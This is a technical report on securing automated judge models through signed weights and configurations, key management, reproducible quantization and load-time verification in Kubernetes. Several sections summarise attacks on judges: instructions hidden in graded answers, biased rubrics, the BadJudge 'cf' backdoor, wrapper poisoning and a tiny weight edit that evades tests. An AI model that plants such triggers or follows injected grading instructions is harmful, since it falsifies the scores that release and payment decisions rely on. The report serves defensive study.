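# Supply-chain security for an automated judge model: signed weights, key management, workload isolation and tamper-evident logs

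## What a judge service consists of and how its verdicts can be falsified

A judge model is an AI model that reads an answer from another model or a person and returns a score, a label or a preference. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers use judge models to rank systems, filter training data and supply the reward signal in training, and releases and payments can depend on the scores. A judge service runs such a model for others and consists of the stored model file, the software around it and the database that holds its verdicts. Supply-chain security for a judge service means protecting those parts against substitution and tampering, from the developer who trains the model to the person who reads a score. It aims to let the reader check whether the declared judge produced the recorded verdict.

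*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge built on a large language model (LLM) as a function, R = P_θ(X, C). The weights, θ, are the numbers the model learns in training. X is the answer or answers to grade, C is the context (instructions, grading criteria and examples), and R is the verdict. The verdict is an absolute score if X contains one answer, a comparison if it contains two, and a ranking if it contains more. Changing θ, X or C may change R, but the reader sees only R.

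A verdict can also be wrong with all of those inputs intact. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works, reviewed 45, and found attacks on most stages of a judge's life cycle. Some attackers poison the training data. Others reword the rubric, the written grading criteria, so that the judge still agrees with humans on the benchmark but diverges from them elsewhere. The graded party has the easiest method, which is to hide instructions in the answer the judge has to read. One optimised attack of this kind succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against open models, and a bare punctuation mark or an opener such as "Thought process:" produced false passes from some judges in up to 80–90% of cases. The survey also lists twelve biases that occur without an attacker, including a preference for longer answers. The percentages come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

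Signatures don't fix any of these problems, because a verdict from a fooled or biased judge can still be validly signed. The rubric attack is especially hard to address this way. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics above the originals, so a careful reviewer might well have approved and signed one.

### The path of a grading request

The running example is a judge with 70 billion parameters. Its weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. The judge has issued 1,048,576 verdicts so far.

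The judge developer trains the weights and releases them with a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers a model works on, and the chat template is the fixed text that marks where the instructions end and the graded answer begins. The service operator runs a downloader that fetches the 140 GB of files from a model store. A loader then copies the weights into the memory of several graphics processors, and an inference engine runs the model. The processors belong to a cloud host, which also controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers.

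The graded party then sends an answer to the operator's gateway, which checks the caller's credentials and picks a machine. Software behind the gateway extracts plain text from the submitted file, pastes it into the rubric prompt and applies the chat template. The engine runs the model at a particular numerical precision and with particular decoding settings, the rules for choosing each piece of output text. A reward model returns a number, but most other judges return prose, from which a parser has to extract the score. Finally, the service writes a verdict record containing the score, the time, and digests (short fingerprints) of the input, the judge and the configuration. The reader who relies on the score usually sees only the score.

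In this report, the judge configuration means everything besides the weights that affects a score: the tokenizer, chat template, rubric prompt, adapters (small sets of add-on weights), precision, decoding settings and engine version. The serving stack means all the software between the stored weights and the returned verdict, including the downloader, gateway, container runtime and processor drivers.

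The parties have unequal control over this path. The developer fixes the weights but does not control how they are run. The graded party controls one input and has an interest in the outcome. The operator handles nearly every step, and the host could in principle read or alter anything in the machine's memory. The reader, who is harmed by a false verdict, controls nothing. One organisation can also hold several roles. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a funding agency, a model provider, applicants and an auditor, and notes that an agency with its own model fills two of these four roles. A worse combination would be a laboratory that runs a judge over its own models, because it would be both operator and graded party.

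### Terms from cryptography and isolation

A hash function maps data of any length to a fixed-length output called the digest, according to the *hash function* entry published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With an approved function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest or work back from a digest to an input. A 32-byte digest can therefore identify the example judge's 140 GB of weights, and changing a single bit of the weights gives a different digest.

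A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs the data, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature, as NIST's *digital signature* entry describes. A valid signature shows where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but it does not keep the data secret.

Anyone verifying a signature also needs to know whose public key they are using. To establish this, a certificate authority signs a certificate, a document that ties a public key to an identifier such as a company's name. In NIST's wording, the certificate also indicates that the named party has sole control of the private key, which is no longer true if the key is stolen.

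The other three terms concern where the judge runs. A container packages an application with the files it needs and runs it in a partition of the operating system. NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* describes this as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. Containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose all of them.

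A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives stronger separation. The processor encrypts and isolates a region of memory so that, by design, even the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter its contents. Bicakci lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and ARM's CCA as the prominent versions. The hardware also computes a measurement, which is a digest of the code and settings present at startup.

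Remote attestation lets someone check that measurement from another machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, defines three roles. An Attester produces evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party decides whether to trust the Attester. In a TEE, the processor signs the evidence, which contains the measurement and a nonce. The nonce is a one-time value from the checker that stops anyone from presenting an old report as new. The reader of a score is the natural Relying Party, though few readers will check the evidence themselves.

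### Falsifying the verdict of a good judge

Suppose the judge is as good as its developer claims. Its name can still end up on a false verdict in six ways.

| Falsification | Who could do it | Property that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped or altered weights | Operator, host, or an intruder in the model store | Weight integrity: the loaded bytes match the developer's release |
| Changed rubric, precision or other setting | Operator | Configuration integrity: the record identifies every setting that shapes the score |
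| Altered input | Operator, or an intruder in the gateway | Input binding: the record carries a digest of the answer that the graded party sent |
| Replayed result | Operator or graded party | Freshness: the record belongs to one request at one time |
| Score edited after the fact | Anyone who can write to the database | Tamper evidence: a later change leaves a visible mismatch |
| Stolen signing key | Insider or outside attacker | Key custody: only the service can sign, and verifiers can learn that a key is no longer good |

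Bicakci's threat list for grant evaluation includes use of the wrong model or rubric, altered inputs and edited scores. It also includes a host that reads the weights, which leaks a secret but doesn't falsify anything. A judge service that signs its records also needs separate entries for replay and key theft, which the list lacks.

Some disreputable API resellers already substitute one model for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied shadow APIs, which are resellers that claim to pass requests on to official models but don't document the route. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (network addresses, each offering one named model) at three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those typical of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash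 scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as supporting evidence, not proof, and results from three resellers chosen for popularity and model coverage are weak evidence about ordinary cloud providers. For ordinary providers, *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as serving something different from the reference. A flag doesn't prove substitution, because *AgentProv* also shows that a provider's added system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, can make an endpoint serving the correct model fail a test of this kind.

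Readers can learn something about the service from outside by auditing many responses together. *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing method from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each returned text is under the claimed model and counts the outliers. With 200 requests and an operator who diverts a tenth of the traffic to a cheaper model, it detected the main substitutes with a probability between 0.33 and 1.00, depending on the model and the type of request. It detected nothing in one of the two request settings when tested against one previous-generation substitute on its developer's own platform.

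Auditing a judge raises two further difficulties. First, partial substitution isn't visible in any single response, so an audit can find that a tenth of the traffic was diverted without establishing whether one disputed score is genuine. Second, the audits deliberately allow for changes that alter verdicts. *API-TAIL* adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output, before it counts anything. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also treats a temperature change as honest retuning, and flagged a small one only 8% of the time. That is reasonable for a chat service, but changing a judge's temperature changes its configuration, and the record should show it.

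The pinned configuration should probably include the prompt and numerical precision as well as the model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) combines 37 models with five types of prompt and counts each combination as a separate judge, which seems right. Numerical precision deserves at least as much scrutiny, since operators change it to save money and may not think of it as a change of judge. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, shrinks the example judge from 140 GB to about 35 GB at 4 bits, small enough for a single 94 GB graphics card.

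*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect of 4-bit quantization on reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Quantization reversed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the models' preferences between two answers. In one case it changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Because benchmark accuracy reflects only the net change, it fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, a drop any operator would accept.

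Shewale and colleagues approximate the chance of a reversal as Φ(−|m|/σ), where m is the gap between the two answers' scores at full precision, σ is the typical error that quantization adds to that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives a 50% chance of reversal when the scores are equal and about 2% when the gap is twice the typical error. It overestimated the overall rate in all 30 settings with the main family of reward models, but for one judge that answers in text it predicted 23.6% when the true figure was 37.6%. It therefore explains where reversals cluster better than it predicts their number. Larger models reversed fewer decisions (1.1% to 1.6% at 8 billion parameters), but no model tested was near 70 billion. Shewale and colleagues also insist that instability is not damage, since some quantized verdicts are better than the originals, but those verdicts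 still come from a different judge than the one that was benchmarked.

Smaller changes have smaller effects of the same sort. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents models that pick one option from a list, merging an adapter into the main weights changed the top choice in 0.45% to 0.68% of 307,900 decisions. Swapping only the inference software changed about ten of the 1,200 decisions checked. At a rate of half a percent, about 5,200 of the example judge's 1,048,576 verdicts would change. Replacing the evaluator can also move a score while the answers stay fixed, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, and most of the upgrades they tested from one model to the next brought no robust gain. Recording a version number is therefore not enough. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reaches its judges through a routing service that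 can pass a request to different providers, and it concludes that a run which fixes the version but accepts default routing "has pinned a name, not an instrument". Its remedy is to fix the provider as well and record which provider answered each call.

Altered input is hard to define because every service alters its input somewhat. Extracting text from a PDF drops fonts, metadata and perhaps white-on-white text meant to mislead the judge. An operator could use the same step to drop a paragraph that would have lowered the score. Bicakci proposes recording digests of both the original file and the cleaned text. If the cleaning procedure is repeatable, an auditor can redo it and check that the digests match.

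Replay requires no forgery. The graded party can revise an answer for the worse, or sell a different product under the old name, and still present last month's genuine signed score. An operator can also save computation by returning a stored verdict for an answer that resembles an earlier one. Input binding defeats the simpler versions of replay. It does not help when the answer is unchanged but the judge has changed, so the record also needs a timestamp and a value unique to the request.

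A score can be altered in the database months later, or between the model's output and the first write. The second case is easy to overlook and can happen by accident. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot in which the judge returned its verdicts properly but the stored results were false. The parser looked for the word CORRECT before INCORRECT, and because the second word contains the first, it recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The bug was noticed because the tally of 190 correct and none incorrect was implausible for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A bug that affected one verdict in fifty might have gone unnoticed. Signing the stored scores would have preserved the error. The experimenters limited the damage because they had kept the transcripts and could grade them again within minutes. A judge service therefore needs to record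 the parser's version in its configuration and store the judge's raw output.

Theft of the signing key removes the protection that signatures give against the other five. A thief can name the approved weights and rubric, attach the digest of a real answer, write any score and time, and produce a record that passes every signature check. Once the operator of the example judge admits that a key leaked, readers cannot tell from the signatures alone which records under that key came from the service and which came from the thief. Separating them requires evidence that the thief could not have produced with the key, such as a copy of the records that an outside party held before the theft.

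## Signing the judge model and everything that shapes its scores

A reader can detect swapped weights only if the developer has already recorded which files make up the genuine judge. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that open models carry significant supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. Their examples include replacing a model with malware and training one on poisoned data. They suggest that developers use Sigstore, a set of open-source tools first made for signing ordinary software, to sign models and prove facts about the training data.

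The format for signing a judge model and everything that shapes its scores is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets.

### How OMS reduces 140 GB to one signature

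The public model store Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The example judge would then have seven weight files. Suppose it also has five small files: an index to the weights, a model configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and default decoding settings. Signing and checking these 12 files takes five steps.

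1. The signing program hashes each of the twelve files. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the twelve digests take up 384 bytes. The program can also hash large files in portions. Portions of 1 GB would give 140 digests for the weights, and several processor cores could compute them at once.
2. The program lists every file's path and digest in a manifest. OMS encodes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, says the program should put the list in a canonical form, so that the same files always give the same bytes. The program can then compute one root digest for the whole model.
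3. The program signs the statement and wraps statement and signature together in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The private key processes only a few kilobytes, however large the model is.
4. The program puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, a file that also holds what a verifier needs, such as a public key or certificate. The bundle is a detached signature: it sits beside the model as a separate file, and the model's own files don't change.
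5. The verifier's program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares each digest with the signed list. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a small language model made verification fail, although the weights were intact.

A signed manifest of file hashes suits a judge better than two older methods. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could pair the weights of one release with the chat template of another, and every signature would still pass. If the developer signed everything as a single block, editing one line of a template would mean hashing all 140 GB again. With a manifest, the developer hashes only the edited file and signs the new list.

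Verification can succeed on the wrong judge model. Anyone with a Google account can sign an altered judge, and the signature will be valid for that account. The operator therefore has to specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the reference software, explains that verification has no default setting because none would be sensible. The developer's older releases also keep their valid signatures, including any withdrawn because of a flaw, so the operator should also compare the root digest with that of the intended release.

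A valid signature doesn't make a file safe to open. Google (2025) warns that an attacker can exploit some model file formats to run arbitrary code. CoSAI gives the example of an organisation whose policy is to refuse pickle files, one such format. CoSAI also recommends checking the signature after the download and again just before loading.

### Bare keys, certificates and short-lived identities

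OMS does not require a particular signing method. The simplest is a bare key pair, which needs no outside service. However, the signature doesn't identify the signer, so every verifier has to get the public key through a channel they already trust. A bare key also has no expiry date. If the private key leaks, the developer has to tell every verifier individually.

A certificate adds the signer's name and an expiry date. A company that already runs its own certificate authority can use that authority for models without new infrastructure. Self-signed certificates are also allowed, but they give a stranger little more assurance than a bare key because the signer vouches for itself. Either way, the developer holds a long-lived private key, which CoSAI objects to mainly because a thief can use it to sign malicious files. The reference software can use a key that stays inside a hardware device,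 which makes theft harder.

Sigstore's own method, described in its *Taming the Wild West of ML*, doesn't need a long-lived key. The training workflow logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google, and receives a token. Sigstore's certificate authority exchanges the token for a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The workflow signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, an append-only list whose operator can't remove an entry undetected. A verifier can check the model years later because the log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

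The log also records when a rogue employee signs an unauthorised judge in the company's name, but the company will find the entry only if it looks. Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

Short-lived certificates seem the best of the three for a judge that outsiders rely on, but they move the risk to the identity provider and the training workflow, because an attacker who takes over the workflow or the login account gets a valid certificate. They also make each signing event public. A developer with a confidential judge can run a private Sigstore instance, but outsiders then lose their independent view of the log. The signing identity should probably belong to an automated workflow, because verifiers who expect a particular employee's address will have to change their settings when that employee leaves.

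### What a signer can claim

CoSAI sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. An integrity claim is that a model has a certain digest. A provenance claim is that someone made the model by a certain process from certain inputs. A property claim covers anything else, such as the model's score on a benchmark. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A", and the person checking the claim decides whether to believe A.

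For the example judge, the integrity claim is the OMS manifest. A provenance claim would name the judge's base model and preference data. Judge developers often start from someone else's model, and OpenSSF recommends also checking signatures when one model becomes the input for another. A property claim might state how often the judge agrees with human graders, and it should specify the exact configuration that produced that figure.

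Signing a property claim proves who made it, but not that it is true. CoSAI's remedy is that consumers can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. This remedy is weak for a judge model, because by then someone may have used its scores to decide on a release or a payment. A claim about benchmark accuracy is more credible if the signer is a third party who ran the test.

Nearly all current signing is of the first kind, which CoSAI places at the lowest of its three maturity levels. The OMS specification allows further fields, but Maruseac and colleagues list support for them as future work. CoSAI expects signed provenance in later releases of the software.

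OMS is in use, but its adoption is hard to measure. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has included an OMS signature with every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major model store to do so at scale. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported that Google was at the prototype stage. The reference software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, but version 1.1.1 was still labelled "alpha" in October 2025. These accounts come from organisations that built or promoted the format, and none includes the share of public models that are signed.

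### The files a judge's manifest must cover

The operator chooses much of the judge configuration, often long after the developer has signed the release, so a judge service needs two manifests. The developer signs one for the release. The operator signs another, which includes the developer's root digest and everything chosen later.

| Component | Who signs it | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
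| Weight files, index, model configuration | Developer | Replace the judge outright |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Developer | Give the same weights different input for the same answer |
| Adapters | Whoever trained them, then the operator | Change preferences without touching the main weights |
| Quantized weights, with recipe and calibration data | Whoever quantized them | Reverse close decisions, or hide tampering |
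| Rubric prompt and worked examples | Operator | Change what the judge rewards |
| Precision and decoding settings | Operator | Alter scores between runs |
| Text extraction, prompt assembly and score parser | Operator | Alter the answer before grading or the score after it |
| Engine and container image | Operator | Change numerical results, or anything else |

Settings normally given on the command line should be stored in a file, because OMS can sign only files. The check should also reject any file not listed in the manifest. Many frameworks load configuration files automatically, so an extra file in the right folder could change the judge while every listed digest still matched. By default, the OMS software skips git paths, which is harmless as long as the judge uses nothing stored there.

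Signing only the weights leaves most of the items in the table unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who re-uploads a genuine model with its weights unchanged but two supporting files altered. These are a wrapper, which is the code that builds the prompt and formats the output, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. Each file reveals little when a reviewer or scanner inspects it alone, but together they make the wrapper change the model's text after the model has finished.

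Arif and colleagues tried this on fifteen open and closed models with harmless changes, such as an added banner or disclaimer. In the five deployments they examined most closely, the change reached the user 91% to 100% of the time without defences, and 75% to 82% of the time when a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper and settings. This drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps, because a signature on the weights can't stop a wrapper, and Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering of the output.

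Ordinary testing would probably have missed the change, because accuracy on a benchmark of film-review sentiment fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. None of the experiments involved a judge model, but a judge looks like an easier target than a chatbot. Its wrapper already reads the model's text and records a score, and an attacker needs to change only that score.

A signature that also covers the wrapper and settings blocks this attack by construction, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge. This protects against an attacker who tampers with someone else's release and can't sign as the original developer, but not against a dishonest operator who writes the wrapper and can validly sign it. The manifest still commits that operator to one version of the code, which an auditor can later demand and read.

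Arif and colleagues also propose a run-time check that blocks any wrapper whose digest differs from that of a trusted copy. Their program normalizes spacing and removes comments before hashing, so that cosmetic edits don't cause false alarms. This is reasonable for code, but prompts and templates need digests of their exact bytes, because an extra space can change what the tokenizer passes to the model.

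### Quantized copies of a signed judge

An operator who quantizes the example judge runs weights that the developer never signed. Third parties often quantize models for local use. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) examines whether an outsider can repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

The researchers took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format that the program llama.cpp uses. Two contained no weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one typical file from each, read its header, and looked for four inputs: the original weights, the version of the quantizing software, the calibration data and the build environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings). Calibration data here means an importance matrix, a set of statistics the quantizer uses to determine which weights matter most.

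None of the 198 repositories recorded all four, which was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories, and 19 named the software release in their descriptions. This result measures only what publishers write down, and Liu and Tsai note that someone who guesses the missing details may be able to reproduce the files.

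They then tried it on eight quantized files, two from each of four repositories by one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced one file. For the other seven, that information omitted one or both of two settings.

- The first is the precision recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a single 4-bit format, but the publisher had kept some parts of three of the models at higher precision, and the standard preset didn't reproduce those choices.
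- The second is a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. It decides whether the processor multiplies and adds in one operation or two, which rounds some results differently and occasionally changes a stored weight.

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on an ordinary x86 processor, and five matched on an ARM processor. The match covered all the weight data but not the descriptive header. Two of the ARM failures happened because the two processors store blocks of zeros differently, which doesn't change any value. The remaining file came from an older software release whose output depends on other details of the build machine, and Liu and Tsai did not find the right combination of those details.

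Liu and Tsai recomputed one importance matrix from the publisher's calibration text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The entries differed by only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to release the matrix itself and sign its digest.

These details matter because a signature on the quantized file does not show that the file came from the original weights. Liu and Tsai write the conversion as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where Q is the quantized file, W the original weights, θ the recipe, C the calibration data, M the tokenizer and other attached text, and E the build environment. The developer signs a digest of W. The quantizer can sign a digest of Q, but that proves only who published Q, and a quantizer who slipped a backdoor into the weights could produce an equally valid signature. To establish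 that Q came from W, someone has to run T again and compare digests.

The comparison works only if honest people get the same file. When E is unknown, honest work can produce several different files, so a mismatch no longer proves tampering. Accepting small differences and rejecting only large ones would let some tampering through. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing the compiler setting alone altered 0.22% of the weights. A statistical test that allows for such differences would also accept about two million small deliberate edits.

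A targeted attacker needs to change far fewer values. Liu and Tsai edited only the stored values for a single output word, keeping every edit below the test's threshold, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed it. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and they didn't try it on a judge. But many judges output their verdict as a single word or digit, so an attacker would want this kind of edit.

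Checking a random sample of the file doesn't save much work. If an attacker has altered m of the file's N blocks and the verifier recomputes k of them, the chance of catching the attacker is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). The example judge has about 273 million blocks of 256 weights each. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would need to recompute about 8.2 million to be 95% sure of detection. Those blocks would be scattered over the whole file, so the verifier would still have to download all 140 GB of the original.

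Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of every input (W, θ, C, E and M), so that independent rebuilders can repeat the work and publish whether the result matched. They also recommend turning off floating-point contraction by default. With it off, both test machines produced identical files for all four quantized formats in their main comparison, and any loss in quality was too small to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not adopted the change.

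For a judge service, it is simpler for the developer to produce the 4-bit version, benchmark it and sign it along with the original. Readers then have to trust only the developer, whom they already trust for the original weights, though this doesn't prove that the conversion was honest.

The study's findings may not fully carry over to a large judge in a data centre, because its largest model had 14 billion parameters and all the quantizing ran on CPUs. Liu and Tsai did not test methods that quantize on GPUs, and they suspect that exact repetition may be impossible there. Repeating the quantization also can't expose a developer who prepares the original weights so that they misbehave only after quantization, because the conversion is done correctly and every digest matches.

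### A poisoned judge with a valid signature

A developer can also sign a corrupted judge without knowing it. The standard demonstration is *BadJudge*, in which Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in judge models. A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The researchers added the meaningless token "cf" to some training examples, relabelled those examples with the top score, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the data to score answers from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, which the attacker would submit for judging, to put "cf" in every answer.

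Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data raised the attacker's average score from 1.4 to 4.6. The attacker received the top score 81.2% of the time according to the paper's results, though its introduction gives 76.4%. At 10% poisoning, the average reached 4.9. Putting the trigger in the rubric instead of the answer also worked, producing the top score 67.5% of the time at the same rate of poisoning.

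The 1% result assumes an attacker who can choose which examples to poison and change their labels, which in practice means an insider or someone who supplies ready-made weights. Attackers who could only plant text on websites and hope the developer collected it did much worse. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the "cf" trigger raised their average score only from 1.31 to 2.33. Two less conspicuous triggers lowered it slightly.

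Tong and colleagues also attacked a guardrail, a judge that decides whether a request is safe, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the result. After 10% poisoning, the guardrail passed unsafe requests as safe 89% of the time according to the abstract, 83.9% according to the main text and 82.87% according to the results table. Al Masoud and colleagues repeat the 83.9% in their survey. The table is probably the best guide, and it also shows that the guardrail made the same mistake 45.03% of the time before any poisoning. The attack was therefore serious, but it raised the error rate by about 38 percentage points, less than the quoted figures alone suggest.

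A signature would not have caught any of this, because the developer hashes the weights after training and the manifest therefore matches the poisoned judge. A routine accuracy test might not have helped much either. At 10% poisoning with the "cf" trigger, the judge's agreement with a larger commercial model on clean answers rose from 42.5% to 45.0%. Both figures are low, and a stronger judge might have shown more damage. If someone later discovers that a dataset is poisoned, the developer can use signed provenance to find every judge trained on it.

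Tong and colleagues found one effective defence, averaging the weights of two judges trained from the same base model. In their strongest attack setting, this cut the attacker's rate of top scores from 93.8% to zero, even though both judges contained backdoors. However, the attackers in the experiment had not designed their triggers to survive averaging. The averaged model is also a new judge, so it needs its own benchmark results and signature.

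Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 deliberately poisoned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and tests whether a detection method can recover the trigger. It realistically assumes that the defender has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Some of the poisoned models had unusual results on truthfulness tests, which helped reveal them, and analysing the weights substantially reduced false detections. The benchmark's four attack goals include making a model misclassify unsafe text, which resembles the guardrail attack, but not inflating a judge's scores. A judge developer could test a detector for that attack by planting a score-raising trigger in a spare copy of the judge.

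## Checking the signature when the model is loaded

The developer's signature on the example judge is useful only if a program checks it before grading starts. Where that check can go depends on how the weights reach the graphics processors (GPUs). The cases below use Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises containers on a group of machines called a cluster. It runs containers in pods, small groups that share one machine and can share files. On KServe, a platform for serving models on top of Kubernetes, weights usually reach the GPUs in four stages, and an operator could check the signature at any of them.

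1. **Admission.** The operator submits a specification that names the software to run and the address of the model. The cluster can apply rules to this text and reject it. It has not fetched any weights yet.
2. **Download.** A program called the storage initializer copies the 140 GB from the model store and exits before the model server starts.
3. **Disk.** The files stay on a volume, a storage area that the pod's containers can share, until the model server opens them.
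4. **Loading.** The model server parses the files and copies the weights into GPU memory.

Admission is the most convenient stage, because one rule can cover the whole cluster and existing tools already enforce such rules for container images. But an admission check can't verify files that the storage initializer fetches afterwards. The specification contains only their address, and whoever controls the store can change the files at that address after the check. The cluster could look up the files' digest at admission and write it into the specification, but a later program would still have to check the downloaded files against that digest.

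### Delivery paths in KServe

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compares four ways for KServe to deliver a model. The times below are for a 140 GB model, measured from when a pod is created to its first prediction.

| Delivery path | Who fetches the weights | Can admission cover the bytes? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
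| Loose files from a storage bucket | Storage initializer | No | 39 min | 41 min |
| Container image in a helper container ("modelcar") | Container runtime | Yes | 77 min | 16 s |
| Container image mounted as a volume | Container runtime, on Kubernetes' orders | Yes | 76 min | 12 s |
| Container image fetched by the initializer | Storage initializer | No | Not measured | Not measured |

Admission checks work for container images because a specification can name an image by its digest, and the container runtime accepts only bytes that match. An operator can also name an image by a tag, a label that the image's owner can later move to a different image. The example of a mounted image in Kubernetes (2024) uses the tag "v1" and a setting that makes each machine reuse any copy it already holds. If an operator did the same with a judge, two machines could run different models under one name.

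Kubernetes' support for mounted images became stable only in version 1.36. *KEP-4639*, the proposal behind the feature, lists model delivery among its intended uses. Admission tools still need custom configuration to find a model image mounted this way. Packaging the judge as an image also creates a new object with its own digest. The developer's signature doesn't cover this new object, so whoever builds the image should check that signature and then sign the image.

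The first start from an image took about twice as long as a plain download because the container runtime writes the image to disk and then uses the disk again to unpack it. Later starts were fast because the image was already on the machine. The storage initializer keeps nothing for reuse, so it downloaded all 140 GB on every start.

Kliukovkin measured these times on one cloud machine, which had a fairly slow disk and also hosted the model store. The 2, 14 and 140 GB artefacts were the size of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, but they consisted of random bytes around one tiny real model. The times therefore don't include loading weights onto GPUs. Kliukovkin wrote the code for two of the four paths, and has published the test programs and raw data so others can repeat the work.

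### The cost of hashing 140 GB

When a judge model arrives as loose files, the storage initializer is the first part of the platform to handle them. Kliukovkin proposes that it check the files against either an expected digest or an OMS signature. It could hash each file as it arrives or hash them all in a second read after the download.

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
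| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, within measurement error. A separate pass added almost 20 minutes at 140 GB. Most of that time was probably spent reading the disk, because the pass read about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit of 131 MB per second. At 14 GB the separate pass took little time because the files fit in the machine's 32 GB of memory.

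These results may not hold on faster hardware. The 140 GB download ran at only about 63 MB per second, and one processor core can hash much faster than that. If the files arrived at several gigabytes per second, a single core might not keep up, and the operator would have to spread the hashing over several cores. A separate pass would also take less time on a fast disk. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify the signature itself. That time doesn't grow with the size of the model, but verification can require requests to outside servers.

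When Kliukovkin described this work in July 2026, KServe's maintainers had merged the mounted-image path, but the path in which the initializer fetches an image and the design for checking digests and signatures (RFC #5789) were still under review. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) does not list the new image paths or signature checks among the main changes in the April release. An operator should therefore not assume that KServe checks the judge's signature. This matters because KServe can load models from cloud buckets, web addresses, Git repositories and Hugging Face, and Kliukovkin believes, from the platform's documentation and defaults, that most deployments use loose files.

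An operator can add a signature check separately. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies a signed model on a mounted volume against a named signer. The add-on checks only pods that carry a particular label, so if someone forgets the label, the model isn't verified. The add-on also can't require a specific digest. IBM tells users of its Granite models to verify the signature by hand after downloading, and calls model signing experimental. Manual verification is reasonable for one researcher with one copy, but it doesn't suit a judge service that starts new pods automatically, because each pod may download the files again with nobody there to run the command.

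### Tampering after the check, restarts and old releases

Hashing during the download confirms what arrived, but the model server reads the files later. Anyone who can write to the volume in the meantime can replace a judge that has already passed the hash check. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In a KServe pod, the replacement could come from another container or from a person with permission to run commands inside the pod. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server read-only access to the volume, which stops the server, but not the other containers, from altering the files. The design relies on those containers and the machine itself being trustworthy.

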